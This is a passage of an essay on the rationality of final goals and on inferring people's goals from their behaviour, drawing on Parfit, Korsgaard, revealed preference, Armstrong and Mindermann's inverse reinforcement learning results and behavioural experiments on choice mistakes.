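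Street replies that if the truth about what is worth wanting does not depend on what any of us thinks, we have no more right to expect that we have found it than someone with one lottery ticket has to expect to win. This is because there are very many possible views, and a coherent grass counter would be as confident of his as we are of ours.

The lottery comparison is weaker than it looks, because we know from how lotteries work that a ticket is unlikely to win, but we have no similar reason to give every view about what matters the same chance of being true. Agony seems clearly worse than leaving the grass on a lawn uncounted. But a grass counter could defend his own view in the same way, so this reply will satisfy people who already trust their judgment but won't give them an argument against him.

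### Goals that survive reflection

Some philosophers judge final goals by asking what a person would want after learning the facts and thinking clearly. This test is meant to be stricter than the Humean view without relying on independent truths about what is worth wanting.

Richard Brandt's version required people to bring the relevant information to mind vividly and repeatedly, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. For example, a man may dislike all dogs because one bit him when he was three. His dislike is irrational by Brandt's standard if it would fade once he had thought often enough about how most dogs behave. In Williams's similar account, sound deliberation corrects false beliefs and may also involve imagining what something would be like, so it can give a person new desires and remove old ones.

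Smith thought that a fully rational person would also make her desires more coherent and unified. He thought that what we have reason to do depends on what our fully rational selves would want us to do, and he expected that fully rational people would end up agreeing.

These tests are attractive because a person can fail them by her own standards. We tell the man only that he would dislike dogs less if he thought about them properly, not that he ought to like them. The tests also build on Hume, who allowed that a desire can be called unreasonable when it depends on a false belief.

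Parfit objected with an updated version of Hume's example. Suppose that someone knows the facts, thinks clearly and would still rather have the world destroyed than his finger scratched. If he owned a doomsday machine, these tests would make it rational for him to use it. A defender could answer that nobody with this preference is thinking clearly. But if that is true by definition, the definition already assumes which desires are irrational. The same problem arises when we decide which influences distort a person's thinking, for instance whether an illness such as anorexia does.

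The defender might instead predict that clear thinkers would never in fact want such a thing. Parfit thought this was hard to know. Even if it were true, he said, a complete theory should still specify whether the desire would be irrational.

Smith's prediction of agreement faces the same doubt. Philosophers sometimes imagine an ideally coherent version of the Roman emperor Caligula, who wants above all to make other people suffer. It is hard to see what fact or argument would change his mind. If none would, Smith must either give up the prediction or insist that Caligula is not fully rational and explain where his reasoning went wrong.

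The table applies each view to the joyless grass counter and the moon-watcher, assuming that both have consistent preferences, know all the ordinary facts and have thought long and hard about what they want.

| View | Joyless grass counter | Moon-watcher |
|---|---|---|
| Humean view with a desire-based theory | Has a reason to count | Has no reason to avoid agony under a new moon, unless her later reasons count now |
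| Scanlon's narrow use of "irrational" | Perhaps mistaken about what is worth doing, but not irrational | Perhaps mistaken about what matters, but not irrational |
| Parfit | Has no reason to count, and his desire is irrational | Has a reason to avoid the agony, and is irrational to ignore it |
| Brandt | Not irrational, if vivid knowledge of the facts leaves his desire intact | Not irrational, if vivid knowledge of the facts leaves her indifference intact |
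| Williams | Has a reason to count | Has no reason to avoid the agony unless something else she cares about would lead her to |
| Smith | Has a reason to count only if fully rational people would agree that someone in his position should | Has more thinking to do, if full rationality would remove her indifference |

These philosophers need not say that the moon-watcher is bad at means-ends reasoning, since she may read the lunar tables perfectly and book every operation for the right night. Parfit would still call her irrational, but he could not change her mind by correcting her astronomy.

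## Why behaviour alone cannot reveal the goal

We know what the moon-watcher wants only because the philosopher who invented her told us. With a real person, an observer usually has to start from what the person does. If the observer strictly applies the natural assumption that people want whatever their actions pursue, nobody will ever count as instrumentally irrational.

### Ends that nobody can fail to pursue

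Broome describes a man in a burning hotel who intends to live but sits singing on the windowsill. If a person's end is whatever he is pursuing, this description must be wrong. The man's end would be to sit and sing, which he does. By the same reasoning, the weak-willed stamp collector who goes into the nearer shop to escape the rain must have cared more about staying dry than about 25 stamps.

Christine Korsgaard turned this problem against the followers of Hume. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, first published in 1997, Korsgaard (2008) argues that their tradition cannot explain how the principle of taking the means to our ends could guide anyone. She restated the objection in a lecture, *The Myth of Egoism* (1999). With its steps laid out, it goes like this:

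1. A principle can guide people only if they are able to violate it.
2. Suppose that whenever someone fails to take the means to an end, we conclude either that he did not really want the end or that he was mistaken about how to reach it.
3. If he did not want the end, he had no need to take the means.
4. If he was mistaken, his action made sense given what he believed.
5. So nobody ever violates the principle by his own lights, and it cannot guide anyone.

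The fourth step covers people like the woman who mistook petrol for gin. On the view Korsgaard attacks, a heroin addict who wants to be happy has the same kind of problem, because addiction must have clouded his mind so badly that he thinks the drug is compatible with his happiness.

She also thinks this view turns advice into prediction. "You ought to see a dentist" would mean only that you would be motivated to go if you understood what a visit would do for you. "Ought" would have the same sense as when we say that someone who left the office an hour ago ought to be home by now. We might predict equally well that people will cry and stamp their feet when we criticise them, but nobody thinks reason requires them to.

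Korsgaard holds that to will an end is to commit yourself to taking the means to it. People can break their commitments, so they can be instrumentally irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the objection that someone may pursue an end in which he sees nothing good, and may pursue it well or badly, yet it is hard to see what he has committed himself to.

Her account reverses the order of events in the addict's case. He takes heroin because addiction has weakened his self-control, and only then tells himself that just this once will do no harm. On either account, someone watching him would see him take the heroin and hear him make an excuse.

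The philosopher Stephen Finlay would rather give up the principle. In *Against All Reason*, he argues that a genuine requirement of reason must be one that people can violate and can reasonably be expected to meet, and that no version of the principle passes both tests. Suppose someone values world peace but believes the only way to achieve it is to slaughter half the world's population. We can't reasonably demand that he either start killing or stop valuing peace. So the principle can apply only to ends that a person has in some sense set himself to achieve, not to everything he wants. But the more closely we tie having an end to pursuing it, the harder it is to see how anyone could have an end and fail to pursue it.

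A difficulty for Finlay is that people sometimes seem to neglect the means to their ends out of rage, grief or depression, without any false belief. He has to say that they did not have those ends in the relevant sense. On his view, the weak-willed collector actually has a different goal. Korsgaard distinguishes weakness of will from having a different goal, but if she is right, a person's goal must be something more than what he pursues, and an observer needs another way to find out what it is.

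### Revealed preference

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences in terms of choices, without referring to mental states. This idea is known as revealed preference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it was highly influential, but economists have largely not followed it, and Samuelson himself may have changed his mind.

Revealed preference still allows for some mistakes. If a man picks the cheaper shop on Monday and the more expensive one on Tuesday, with both open each day, his choices conflict, at least until someone redescribes them. But by Samuelson's definition, a man who always goes to the more expensive shop prefers it, even if he has been misreading the price list for years.

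Critics also complained that it is circular to say that people act on their desires if we can learn their desires only from their actions. *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, an essay by the economist Murray Rothbard, answers that human action is by its nature motivated by desires and ends, so we can deduce particular desires from what people do. But even if some desire lies behind every action, we still need to know which one. The collector in the more expensive shop may want blue stamps, or he may want as many stamps as possible and have a faulty price guide.

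This example shows that choices depend on beliefs as well as wants. The philosopher Francesco Guala describes preferences as dispositions that depend on what a person believes, and thinks they should not be identified with either patterns of behaviour or mental states. Berneman (2016) argues in *A Critique of Hausman's Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory* that beliefs and preferences together are not sufficient for choice, so we could not infer people's preferences from their choices even if we knew their beliefs. The weak-willed collector, whose beliefs and preferences both favour the cheaper shop, shows why this could be right.

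Companies face a practical version of this problem. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) describes how Netflix first tried to predict people's film ratings, but later found that tracking what they watched was more useful for its business. The paper also cites an experiment in which some people clicked on more links because they were having trouble finding what they wanted. Anyone who took clicks as a sign of satisfaction would have mistaken their frustration for enjoyment.

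### Splitting behaviour into a goal and a planner

Computer scientists have tried to infer what people want from what they do, in a field called inverse reinforcement learning. Most of their methods assume that people choose the best action, or choose it with occasional random errors. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann asked what happens if we do not know how rational a person is. They used three definitions:

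- A policy is a complete description of what an agent does in each situation.
- A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, according to how much the agent wants to take it.
- A planner is whatever turns the agent's reward function into its policy, including all its errors and biases.

The six stamp collectors who only want as many stamps as possible have the same reward function but different planners. One planner contains a false belief about prices, another makes arithmetic errors, and so on. The collector who wants blue stamps has a different reward function and may have a perfect planner.

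Armstrong and Mindermann make the observer's job as easy as they can by assuming that she already knows the agent's entire policy, including what it would do in situations that never come up. She only has to find the planner and reward function that produced this policy.

An agent's observed policy does not rule out any reward function, because for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces the observed policy, whatever the agent wants.

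The smallest example has one situation and two actions. An agent can "buy dear" or "buy cheap", and it always buys dear. Every agent in the table would do this.

| Agent | Reward for buying dear / cheap | How it chooses | How well it serves its own goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect planner | 1 / 0 | Takes the action it wants most | As well as possible |
| Reversed planner | −1 / 0 | Takes the action it wants least | As badly as possible |
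| Indifferent planner | Any numbers | Buys dear whatever it wants | Depends on the numbers |

Revealed preference always assumes the perfect planner, so it always implies that the agent got what it wanted, which is the conclusion Korsgaard objected to. But the reversed planner fits the behaviour equally well, and under that interpretation the agent failed completely.

Suppose an agent wants to buy either at a high price or at a low one. It could have any of four planners: one that does what the agent wants, one that does the opposite, one that always buys high and one that always buys low. Combining each planner with each want gives eight possibilities. Seeing the agent buy high rules out four of them. The agent wants to buy high in two of the remaining four and low in the other two, so if we started by treating all eight as equally likely, the two wants are still equally likely.

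Suppose we are initially 70 per cent sure that the agent does what it wants, and give each of the other planners a 10 per cent chance. If the agent wants to buy at a high price, we have a 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8 chance of seeing it do so. If it wants to buy at a low price, the chance of seeing it buy at a high price is only 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. So after watching it buy at a high price, we should be 80 per cent confident that it wants to. The observation is the same as before, and we can learn from it only because we have assumed something about how the agent chooses.

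### Why more watching does not help

Watching an agent for longer can settle some questions about its goal, but only if we assume something about how it chooses. If the collector always goes to the more expensive shop, we may not know whether he likes the blue stamps or the shopkeeper. We can find out by moving the blue stamps next door, provided we assume that he goes after what he likes. Without that assumption, his behaviour in the new situation fits every reward function too. If he follows the stamps, he might love them, or he might hate them and always do the opposite of what he wants.

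People with opposite goals can act alike for quite ordinary reasons, so an example need not sound as absurd as a man who always defeats his own wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, and he can beat her only if he holds two particular cards. Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, so they will compare hands and the winner will take the money.

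Suppose Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want to win, and have worked out from the cards that Bob probably can't beat her. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he has the two cards he needs to beat her. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, but either could lead her to call, because each is paired with a different belief about Bob's cards.

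In practice, we could learn more by watching Alice play a hand in which she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, but point out that we would again be assuming a lot about how her choices relate to her wants. They also consider looking at the procedure she uses to decide. If she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half, she seems to want the money. If she estimates it from Bob's manner and calls when it is below one half, she seems to want Bob. But this works only if we know which part of the procedure is her estimate of winning, and the parts of a human brain are not labelled.

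Armstrong and Mindermann call their result an instance of Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". The comparison is good in one respect, because both inferences need an extra premise. But it could mislead, because Alice's goal may be a plain fact about her even if we cannot deduce it from what she does.

### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Scientists often have many theories that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this principle does not rule out reversed and indifferent planners, although we might expect it to.

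One way to measure the complexity of an explanation is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that the shortest program for everything a certain collector does is 1,000 lines long, that a sensible account of his goals and biases takes 1,500 lines, and that simple instructions take 5.

Any program for a planner and a reward function becomes a program for the policy if we add an instruction to run the planner on the reward function. The shortest program for the collector's policy has 1,000 lines and this instruction takes five, so no explanation of him can be shorter than 995 lines. But we can also build explanations from the policy itself. We can say that he wants nothing and just follows the policy, or that he wants to do exactly what the policy makes him do and is perfectly rational. With a few more instructions, we can say that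 he wants to avoid doing exactly that and always chooses the worst option. Each of these takes only slightly more than 1,000 lines, so they are all among the simplest explanations.

We also cannot use simplicity to tell whether a goal or its opposite is the right one. We can take the sensible account of the collector, reverse the sign of every number in the reward function, and have the planner reverse them back before using them. The new account is only a few lines longer and predicts the same behaviour, but it describes a man who hates stamps as much as the original man loved them.

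Armstrong and Mindermann prove both claims, but only for a "reasonable" programming language. The length of a program depends on the language, and someone could invent a language in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible account of the collector and every other account is enormously long. They count a language as reasonable if building these odd accounts from any other account adds little length. Once we accept this condition, the proofs are very short, so a critic might say that the results follow mostly from the definition. In the definition's defence, the operations are elementary, such as reversing a sign or finding the largest number in a list. A language that needed very long programs for them would look as if someone had designed it to give the answer they wanted.

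Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that counting running time does not help rule out the odd explanations if the planner can read the reward function's code and take a shortcut. Without the shortcut, some of these explanations would be slow to run, because the perfect planner would have to consult the whole policy once for every action it considers. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude their three examples, but they argue that other odd explanations could divide the complexity in any proportion we asked for.

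Their further claim, that sensible explanations are more complex than the simplest ones, is only a conjecture. They give three arguments for it:

- A sensible account needs a lot of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include the size of every such bias in every situation.
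- People disagree about which choices are rational. The psychologists Slovic and Tversky found such disagreement over a puzzle much like the one about the $1 million and the $3 million, and some people changed their minds when they heard an argument for the other side. So a sensible account seems to include judgements that the behaviour itself does not settle.
- People have thought about rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to get from behaviour to goals.

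None of this is conclusive, because if a person's brain does contain something like a set of goals and a way of pursuing them, the shortest program for her behaviour might work by describing both. The sensible account would then be about as simple as the odd ones. We still could not use Occam's razor to choose between them, so the conjecture affects only whether simplicity favours the wrong explanations or favours none. Gorman and Armstrong later treated the matter as settled, stating that people's values and irrationalities are together strictly more complex than their behaviour.

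### The cost of guessing wrong

Suppose a friend shops for the collector and tries to buy what he wants. Her regret is how much worse he does, by his own reward function, than if she had chosen perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever the friend does, there is some reward function for which her regret is at least half the greatest regret anyone could have under any reward function. They draw on a theorem that Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved for a similar problem.

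In the smallest example, the collector gets 1 from the purchase he wants and −1 from the other. If the friend buys at a high price when he wanted a low one, her regret is 1 − (−1) = 2, the maximum. If she tosses a coin, he gets an average of 0 whatever he wants, so her regret is 1, the lowest she can guarantee. The theorem implies that watching him shop won't let her rule out a result this bad. It concerns the worst case, so it doesn't imply that a sensible friend will usually do this badly.

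Gorman and Armstrong built a computer model of a system that recommends one video a day. Each simulated user had five preferences and five weaknesses, such as a susceptibility to cliffhangers. Both affected whether the user watched a video to the end, but only the preferences affected how much good the video did them. On that measure, 0 meant the user would have done just as well spending the time on something else.

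One system had full information about the user and picked the video they were most likely to finish. Users finished about 77 per cent of these videos and got an average value of about −2.4. Another system picked the video that best fitted the user's preferences. Users finished only about 46 per cent of those, but the average value was about +3. The exact figures depend on how Gorman and Armstrong set up the model, but an observer who assumed that people finish what they like would have chosen the worse system.

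### Assumptions that people share

People do work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must be relying on shared assumptions that did not come from observation. The two call these "normative assumptions", because they concern which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

Many of these assumptions are so familiar that we hardly notice them. One example from Gorman and Armstrong is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Other assumptions are more debatable, such as that a person's moral values matter more than their tastes.

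To learn from experience that a particular friend shouts when he is happy, we must already have some way of telling that he is happy, such as assuming that people smile when they get what they want. Agreement among observers does not show that such assumptions are true, since people who share a false assumption will also agree. These assumptions may still be fairly reliable among people, who have similar bodies and needs, but we have less reason to trust them when we meet someone whose goals are very unusual.

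### The principle of charity

Philosophers had already argued that we cannot interpret anyone without assuming that they are largely rational. The best-known version is Donald Davidson's principle of charity. In one of his examples, you and a friend see a ketch, a kind of two-masted sailing boat, and your friend calls it a handsome yawl. He may have mistaken it for a yawl, which has its rear mast further back, or he may use the word "yawl" for ketches. You can't tell what he believes without knowing what he means, or the reverse. Davidson thought we escape this circle by assuming that other people's beliefs are mostly true and consistent by our own standards, and that their actions mostly make sense given what they believe and want.

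Davidson argues that if we could find no way of interpreting a creature as largely rational, we would have no grounds for saying that it had beliefs or goals at all. For him, the assumption of rationality is therefore more than a useful guess that might turn out to be wrong. He would say that no man could hate stamps and spend his life skilfully collecting them, because a state that always leads someone to collect stamps cannot be a hatred of stamps. Armstrong and Mindermann, by contrast, treat such a man as a possibility that we exclude by making an assumption.

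Daniel Dennett's view is similar but puts more weight on prediction. We take what he called the intentional stance when we treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predict that it will act accordingly. A chess player does this when she expects a computer to defend its queen. Dennett thought anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict this way has beliefs and desires in the fullest sense.

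Real observers, unlike Armstrong and Mindermann's, do not know an agent's whole policy, and this gives us a reason to reject some of the odd explanations. We can't say that a man wants to do exactly what his policy makes him do until we know what it makes him do. If we assume instead that he wants blue stamps and is fairly sensible, we can predict which shop he will visit tomorrow. However, we would make the same prediction if we thought that he hated blue stamps and always did the opposite of what he wanted. To exclude that possibility, we need something like Davidson's claim about what it is to want something.

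Charity also cannot mean assuming that people are always rational, because that would bring back Korsgaard's problem. Davidson accepted that people sometimes act against their own better judgement, and thought we could recognise this only against a background of actions that make sense. But knowing that most of a man's actions are rational does not tell us which ones are not. Even if the collector is sensible about everything else, his trip to the more expensive shop could be a rare mistake or a sensible choice by a man who likes blue stamps.

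Dennett discussed a boy at a lemonade stand who gives a customer the wrong change. The boy may have subtracted wrongly, misread a coin or forgotten his price. Dennett doubted that there must always be a fact about which false belief is behind such a mistake. If he was right, even a perfect observer could not always tell one kind of blunder from another.

The philosopher Richard Grandy proposed a different principle, the principle of humanity. On this principle, we should suppose that other people's beliefs and desires are connected to each other and to the world in much the same way as ours, rather than interpret people as being as rational as possible. We can then expect them to make the mistakes we would make in their place. This is probably closer to how people interpret one another, and it leads to a sensible conclusion about the boy with the lemonade. But it makes us likely to treat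 unusual goals as familiar mistakes. If most of us would go into the more expensive shop only by accident, we will tend to assume that the man who wants blue stamps has misread the prices.

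## Evidence that separates a mistake from an unusual goal

An observer who only watches a collector go to the more expensive shop every week can explain his behavior with any goal, as long as she can assume anything about how he plans. She can also test him by telling him things he may not know, changing what he gives up with each choice, putting him in new situations, looking at how carefully he plans, and pointing out where his choices conflict with his own principles. Each test relies on an assumption about how he thinks, and some of these assumptions are safer than others.

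### Telling him the prices

When the neighbour told the man in the snow that it was freezing, she was testing his beliefs, because he would turn back only if he had made a mistake.

A worked example shows how much this can add. Suppose we consider three explanations of a collector before we have seen him buy anything:

- There is an 80 per cent chance that he wants as many stamps as possible and knows the prices. He then goes to the more expensive shop only by a slip, on 10 per cent of his trips.
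- There is a 15 per cent chance that he wants as many stamps as possible but believes that the more expensive shop is cheaper. He then goes there on 95 per cent of his trips.
- There is a 5 per cent chance that he wants something only the more expensive shop sells. He then also goes there on 95 per cent of his trips.

We now see him buy at the more expensive shop three times. By Bayes's rule, we multiply the starting probability of each explanation by the probability of what we saw if that explanation is true. This gives 0.80 × 0.1³ = 0.0008 for slips, 0.15 × 0.95³ ≈ 0.1286 for the false belief and 0.05 × 0.95³ ≈ 0.0429 for the unusual goal. Dividing each number by their total, about 0.1723, gives the new probabilities. We then tell him the prices. If he had a false belief, he should now go to the more expensive shop only by a slip, on 10 per cent of his trips, but he goes there twice more.

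| Explanation | At the start | After three purchases | After we tell him the prices and he buys there twice more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goal, occasional slips | 80% | 0.5% | Under 0.1% |
| Ordinary goal, false belief | 15% | 74.7% | 3.2% |
| Unusual goal | 5% | 24.9% | 96.8% |

The first three purchases almost rule out slips, but a false belief is still three times as likely as an unusual goal. Even three hundred purchases would not change that starting ratio, because both explanations predict each purchase equally well. Telling him the prices makes their predictions differ. If he had gone to the cheaper shop on his next trip, the probability of a false belief would have risen to about 98 per cent.

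The test assumes that he believes what we tell him. One of the earlier collectors read the prices in both windows and still insisted that the more expensive shop was cheaper. If there is an even chance that a misinformed collector would ignore us in the same way, the probability of the unusual goal would be only about 40 per cent after the two further purchases.

The collector may also have a second false belief that we have not corrected, for example that stamps from the more expensive shop will be worth a fortune one day. Our calculation also can't assign any probability to an explanation we never thought of, however well it fits. Suppose the collector knows the prices but gives in to the rain and buys at the nearer, more expensive shop. He would keep buying there after we told him the prices, and our calculation would count this as evidence of an unusual goal.

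### Changing what a choice costs

We could identify the collector who gives in to the rain by waiting for a dry day, or by asking him the evening before to order his stamps for delivery. If he now picks the cheaper shop, the rain was probably why he chose the more expensive one before. If he still picks the more expensive shop, neither rain nor distance can explain his choice.

Raising the price of a supposed mistake is less useful. Suppose the more expensive shop starts charging 10 pounds a stamp. A man who never bothered to compare prices may now check them and go to the cheaper shop, and a man who wants blue stamps may go there too because he decides they are not worth 10 pounds each. We learn something about how much each man cares, but not which of them was making a mistake. A change in price helps only when the rival explanations predict different responses to it.

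We also have to assume that the person notices the change, and that it affects only the factor we meant to change. Asking people to choose in advance may not remove all temptation. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe an experiment in which Read and van Leeuwen offered workers a free snack to be delivered a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were probably hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. So a hungry person's order for next week may still reflect his hunger more than his settled tastes.

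### Many choices in new settings

Another approach is to give people a series of new choices and check whether any single goal could explain them all. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, did this online with 1,182 Dutch adults. In each of 25 rounds, a participant divided a budget between two accounts. The computer would pay out only one account, chosen with equal probability, at 0.25 euros a point. The exchange rate between the accounts changed each round.

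Suppose a participant has a budget of 100 in each round. In one round, a point in X costs 1 and a point in Y costs 2, and she takes 20 points in X and 40 in Y. She could have had 40 in X and 20 in Y for only 80. In another round the prices are swapped, and she takes 40 in X and 20 in Y, although 20 in X and 40 in Y would have cost only 80. In each round, she turned down a cheaper combination that she chose in the other. If she always prefers more points to fewer, no utility function fits both choices.

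Choi and colleagues measured such conflicts by how far each person's budgets would have to shrink for the conflicts to disappear. Our participant's would have to shrink by 20 per cent, so she scores 0.80, and someone with no conflicts scores 1. The average score was 0.881. People with higher incomes and more education scored higher on average, and older people scored lower than younger ones.

The score does not depend on what people want, as long as they want the same thing throughout. Someone who puts everything into X in every round gets a perfect 1, even when X is the more expensive account. He may like X, or may not have understood that the computer was equally likely to pay out either account. About 2.5 per cent of participants behaved almost exactly like this.

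To catch people who, for example, always chose X, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each participant's choices, with X and Y swapped, and scored the two sets together. Such a person's choices would conflict badly with their mirror image. The average score fell to 0.733. Using the new score requires assuming that people care only about the money and not about which account it comes from. This is reasonable for a Dutch household with two anonymous accounts, but the original score required no such assumption about goals.

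The experiment also provides some evidence that low scores reflect poor decisions more than complicated tastes. Among households similar in income, education and several other respects, a score one standard deviation higher for the person who managed the finances was associated with 15 to 19 per cent more wealth. People who just had unusual tastes in accounts would have no obvious reason to be poorer. Still, this is a correlation, and some people may both put less effort into experiments and care less about getting rich.

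A low score is therefore better evidence that someone made mistakes than a high score is that they made none. But reading even a low score this way assumes that the person's goal stayed the same for all 25 rounds. A participant who got bored and started trying things out would look confused, though his goal might have changed to enjoying himself.

### Skilled planning towards an odd outcome

The effort a person puts into reaching a strange result is also evidence. If a collector phones the more expensive shop to reserve its stamps and catches an early bus to be there when it opens, he did not go there by accident and is probably not acting on a passing impulse. He could still have a false belief, though. The devoted brother who thinks penicillin makes pneumonia worse might hide the tablets from the nurses very cleverly.

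The test assumes that the plan aims at the odd outcome itself, rather than at something else the agent wrongly expects to come with it. It works best when the plan would make no sense without the odd feature. If the collector phones ahead to ask whether the stamps are blue, and travels only if they are, a mistake about prices cannot explain his trip.

Good planning can also look like a mistake. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes two people, Alice and Beth, who would rather eat at a vegetarian café than have a doughnut, but find doughnuts hard to resist at close range. Alice takes the shortest route to the café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Beth knows she would do the same, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop and reaches the café. An observer who considered only the length of her route would wrongly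 conclude that she was lost.

Evans and colleagues model this weakness with hyperbolic discounting, which in its simplest form divides the value of an outcome by 1 plus the delay. Someone who discounts this way, with the delay in days, values $110 tomorrow at 110/2 = $55, so he would rather have $100 now. But he values $110 in 31 days at 110/32 ≈ $3.44 and $100 in 30 days at 100/31 ≈ $3.23, so he plans to wait for the larger sum. When the thirtieth day comes, he will change his mind and take the $100.

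The researchers then wrote a program that infers a person's tastes and biases from their route. It considers many possible people, each with a different combination of tastes, beliefs, degree of discounting, awareness of their own discounting and tendency to make random errors. It calculates how likely each would be to take the observed route, then applies Bayes's rule as we did with the collector. It can learn about tastes and biases together because it considers only a limited range of people. For example, it excludes a person who always does the opposite of what they want.

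In one test, the program received three walks by the same person, who ate at the doughnut shop twice and took the long way round to the café once. It gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café. A version without this kind of discounting inferred that she preferred doughnuts, and had to treat the café trip as a random error. The researchers also showed the walks to 50 people, and 54 per cent thought she preferred the café.

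That figure had a margin of error of 7 percentage points, so the judges may have been split evenly. There was also no real person whose tastes could settle who was right. Agreement between the program and the judges suggests that the program interprets people roughly as we do. Evans and colleagues want a better standard than human guesses.

Their other experiments show that an interpretation depends on what the observer already knows. In one, 120 people had already seen the walker go to the café twice and knew that she had accurate information about the restaurants. They rated temptation as the best explanation of Alice's walk, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. In another, people without this background wrote their own explanations, and suggested false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. For example, Alice might not have known about a nearer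 doughnut shop, or might have liked the second one better. Beth might have been heading for a noodle shop on the longer route and found it closed.

### What a known bias reveals

If an observer knows exactly how a person's biases lead her astray, her mistakes can reveal more about her goals than perfect planning would.

Suppose Alice starts two minutes from a doughnut shop and five minutes from a café in the opposite direction (the distances are made up). On the way to the café, she would pass a second, identical doughnut shop after three minutes. A doughnut is worth 10 to her, and we want to find out how much she values the café. We know she divides the value of everything by 1 plus the delay in minutes and doesn't foresee that she may give in to temptation on the way.

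1. At the start, the nearest doughnut is worth 10/3 to her, and the café is worth its full value divided by 6. She sets off for the café, so its full value must be more than 20.
2. At the door of the second shop, a doughnut is worth 10, and the café, two minutes away, is worth its full value divided by 3. She goes in, so the café's full value must be less than 30.

We can infer from her lapse that she values the café between two and three times as much as a doughnut. If a perfect planner who ignored delays had gone to the café instead of either shop, we could have inferred only that the planner valued it at more than 10.

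This works only if we have the bias right. An observer who assumed that Alice planned perfectly would see her end up in a doughnut shop and conclude that she preferred doughnuts, which is the opposite of the truth. He would also have to explain why she had not gone to the nearer shop.

### Conflicts with a person's own rules

We can also ask people to judge their own choices, as the statistician Leonard Savage once judged his. When he first considered the two choices below, he preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. A version of the independence axiom, which is part of his own theory of rational choice, rules out this combination. Infante and colleagues recount that he then rewrote the gambles as a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

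| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| Gamble 4 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

In each choice, the two gambles differ only on tickets 1 to 11. On those tickets, Gamble 3 matches Gamble 1, and Gamble 4 matches Gamble 2. Savage reversed one of his preferences and said he had corrected an error.

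Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, first asked 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, whether they wanted certain rules to make choices for them. Six of the rules were standard axioms, including transitivity and independence. The other six were their opposites, such as a rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should get C over A. About 85 per cent accepted each standard axiom, and only about 10 per cent accepted each opposite.

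The participants then chose between lotteries that the researchers had picked because they often lead people to break the axioms. Accepting an axiom made no clear difference to whether people followed it. Finally, the researchers showed participants each conflict between their choices and an axiom they had accepted. Participants could change their choices, drop the axiom, do both or leave everything alone, and real money depended on what they decided. A separate online study of 500 people focused on the independence axiom and its opposite.

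| Rule in conflict with the person's choices | Number of conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six standard axioms, laboratory | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Their opposites, laboratory | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

(In the remaining conflicts, people dropped the rule and changed their choices as well, or made changes that still broke the rule.)

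In the laboratory, people who resolved a conflict between their choice and a standard axiom usually decided that the choice was wrong rather than the axiom. This is good evidence that many of those choices were mistakes by the participants' own standards, provided that they understood the conflict and that their second answer reflects what they want better than their first. But online, people were just as ready to change their choices to fit a silly rule as a sensible one, which suggests that some were only deferring to whatever rule they were shown. People with below-average scores on a test of careful thinking were about twice as likely to follow the independence axiom as to drop it, while those with above-average scores did each about equally often.

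Leaving a conflict alone is also hard to interpret. A participant may be happy with both the rule and the exception, may not see the problem, or may be tired. In a version where people had to pay $1 to make their own choices, they left 33 per cent of conflicts alone at their first chance to revise and 65 per cent at their last.

Two studies from 2026 make the result less general. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the laboratory data, taking into account that many of the answers came from the same people. In only two of six cases were people clearly more willing to correct choices that violated a standard axiom than choices that violated its opposite. The two axioms were transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires someone who picks A from A, B and C to pick A from A and B as well. In a new online experiment on the second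 axiom with 451 Americans, people corrected an average of 21 per cent of their violations, against 7 per cent for its opposite. The effect is therefore real for this axiom, but people left most of their violations uncorrected.

In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) suspected that the silly rules had made the standard axioms look better than they would have alone. They left those rules out, let people reconsider all their choices, including those that broke no rule, and displayed the lotteries in a way that could make a reason to break an axiom easier to see.

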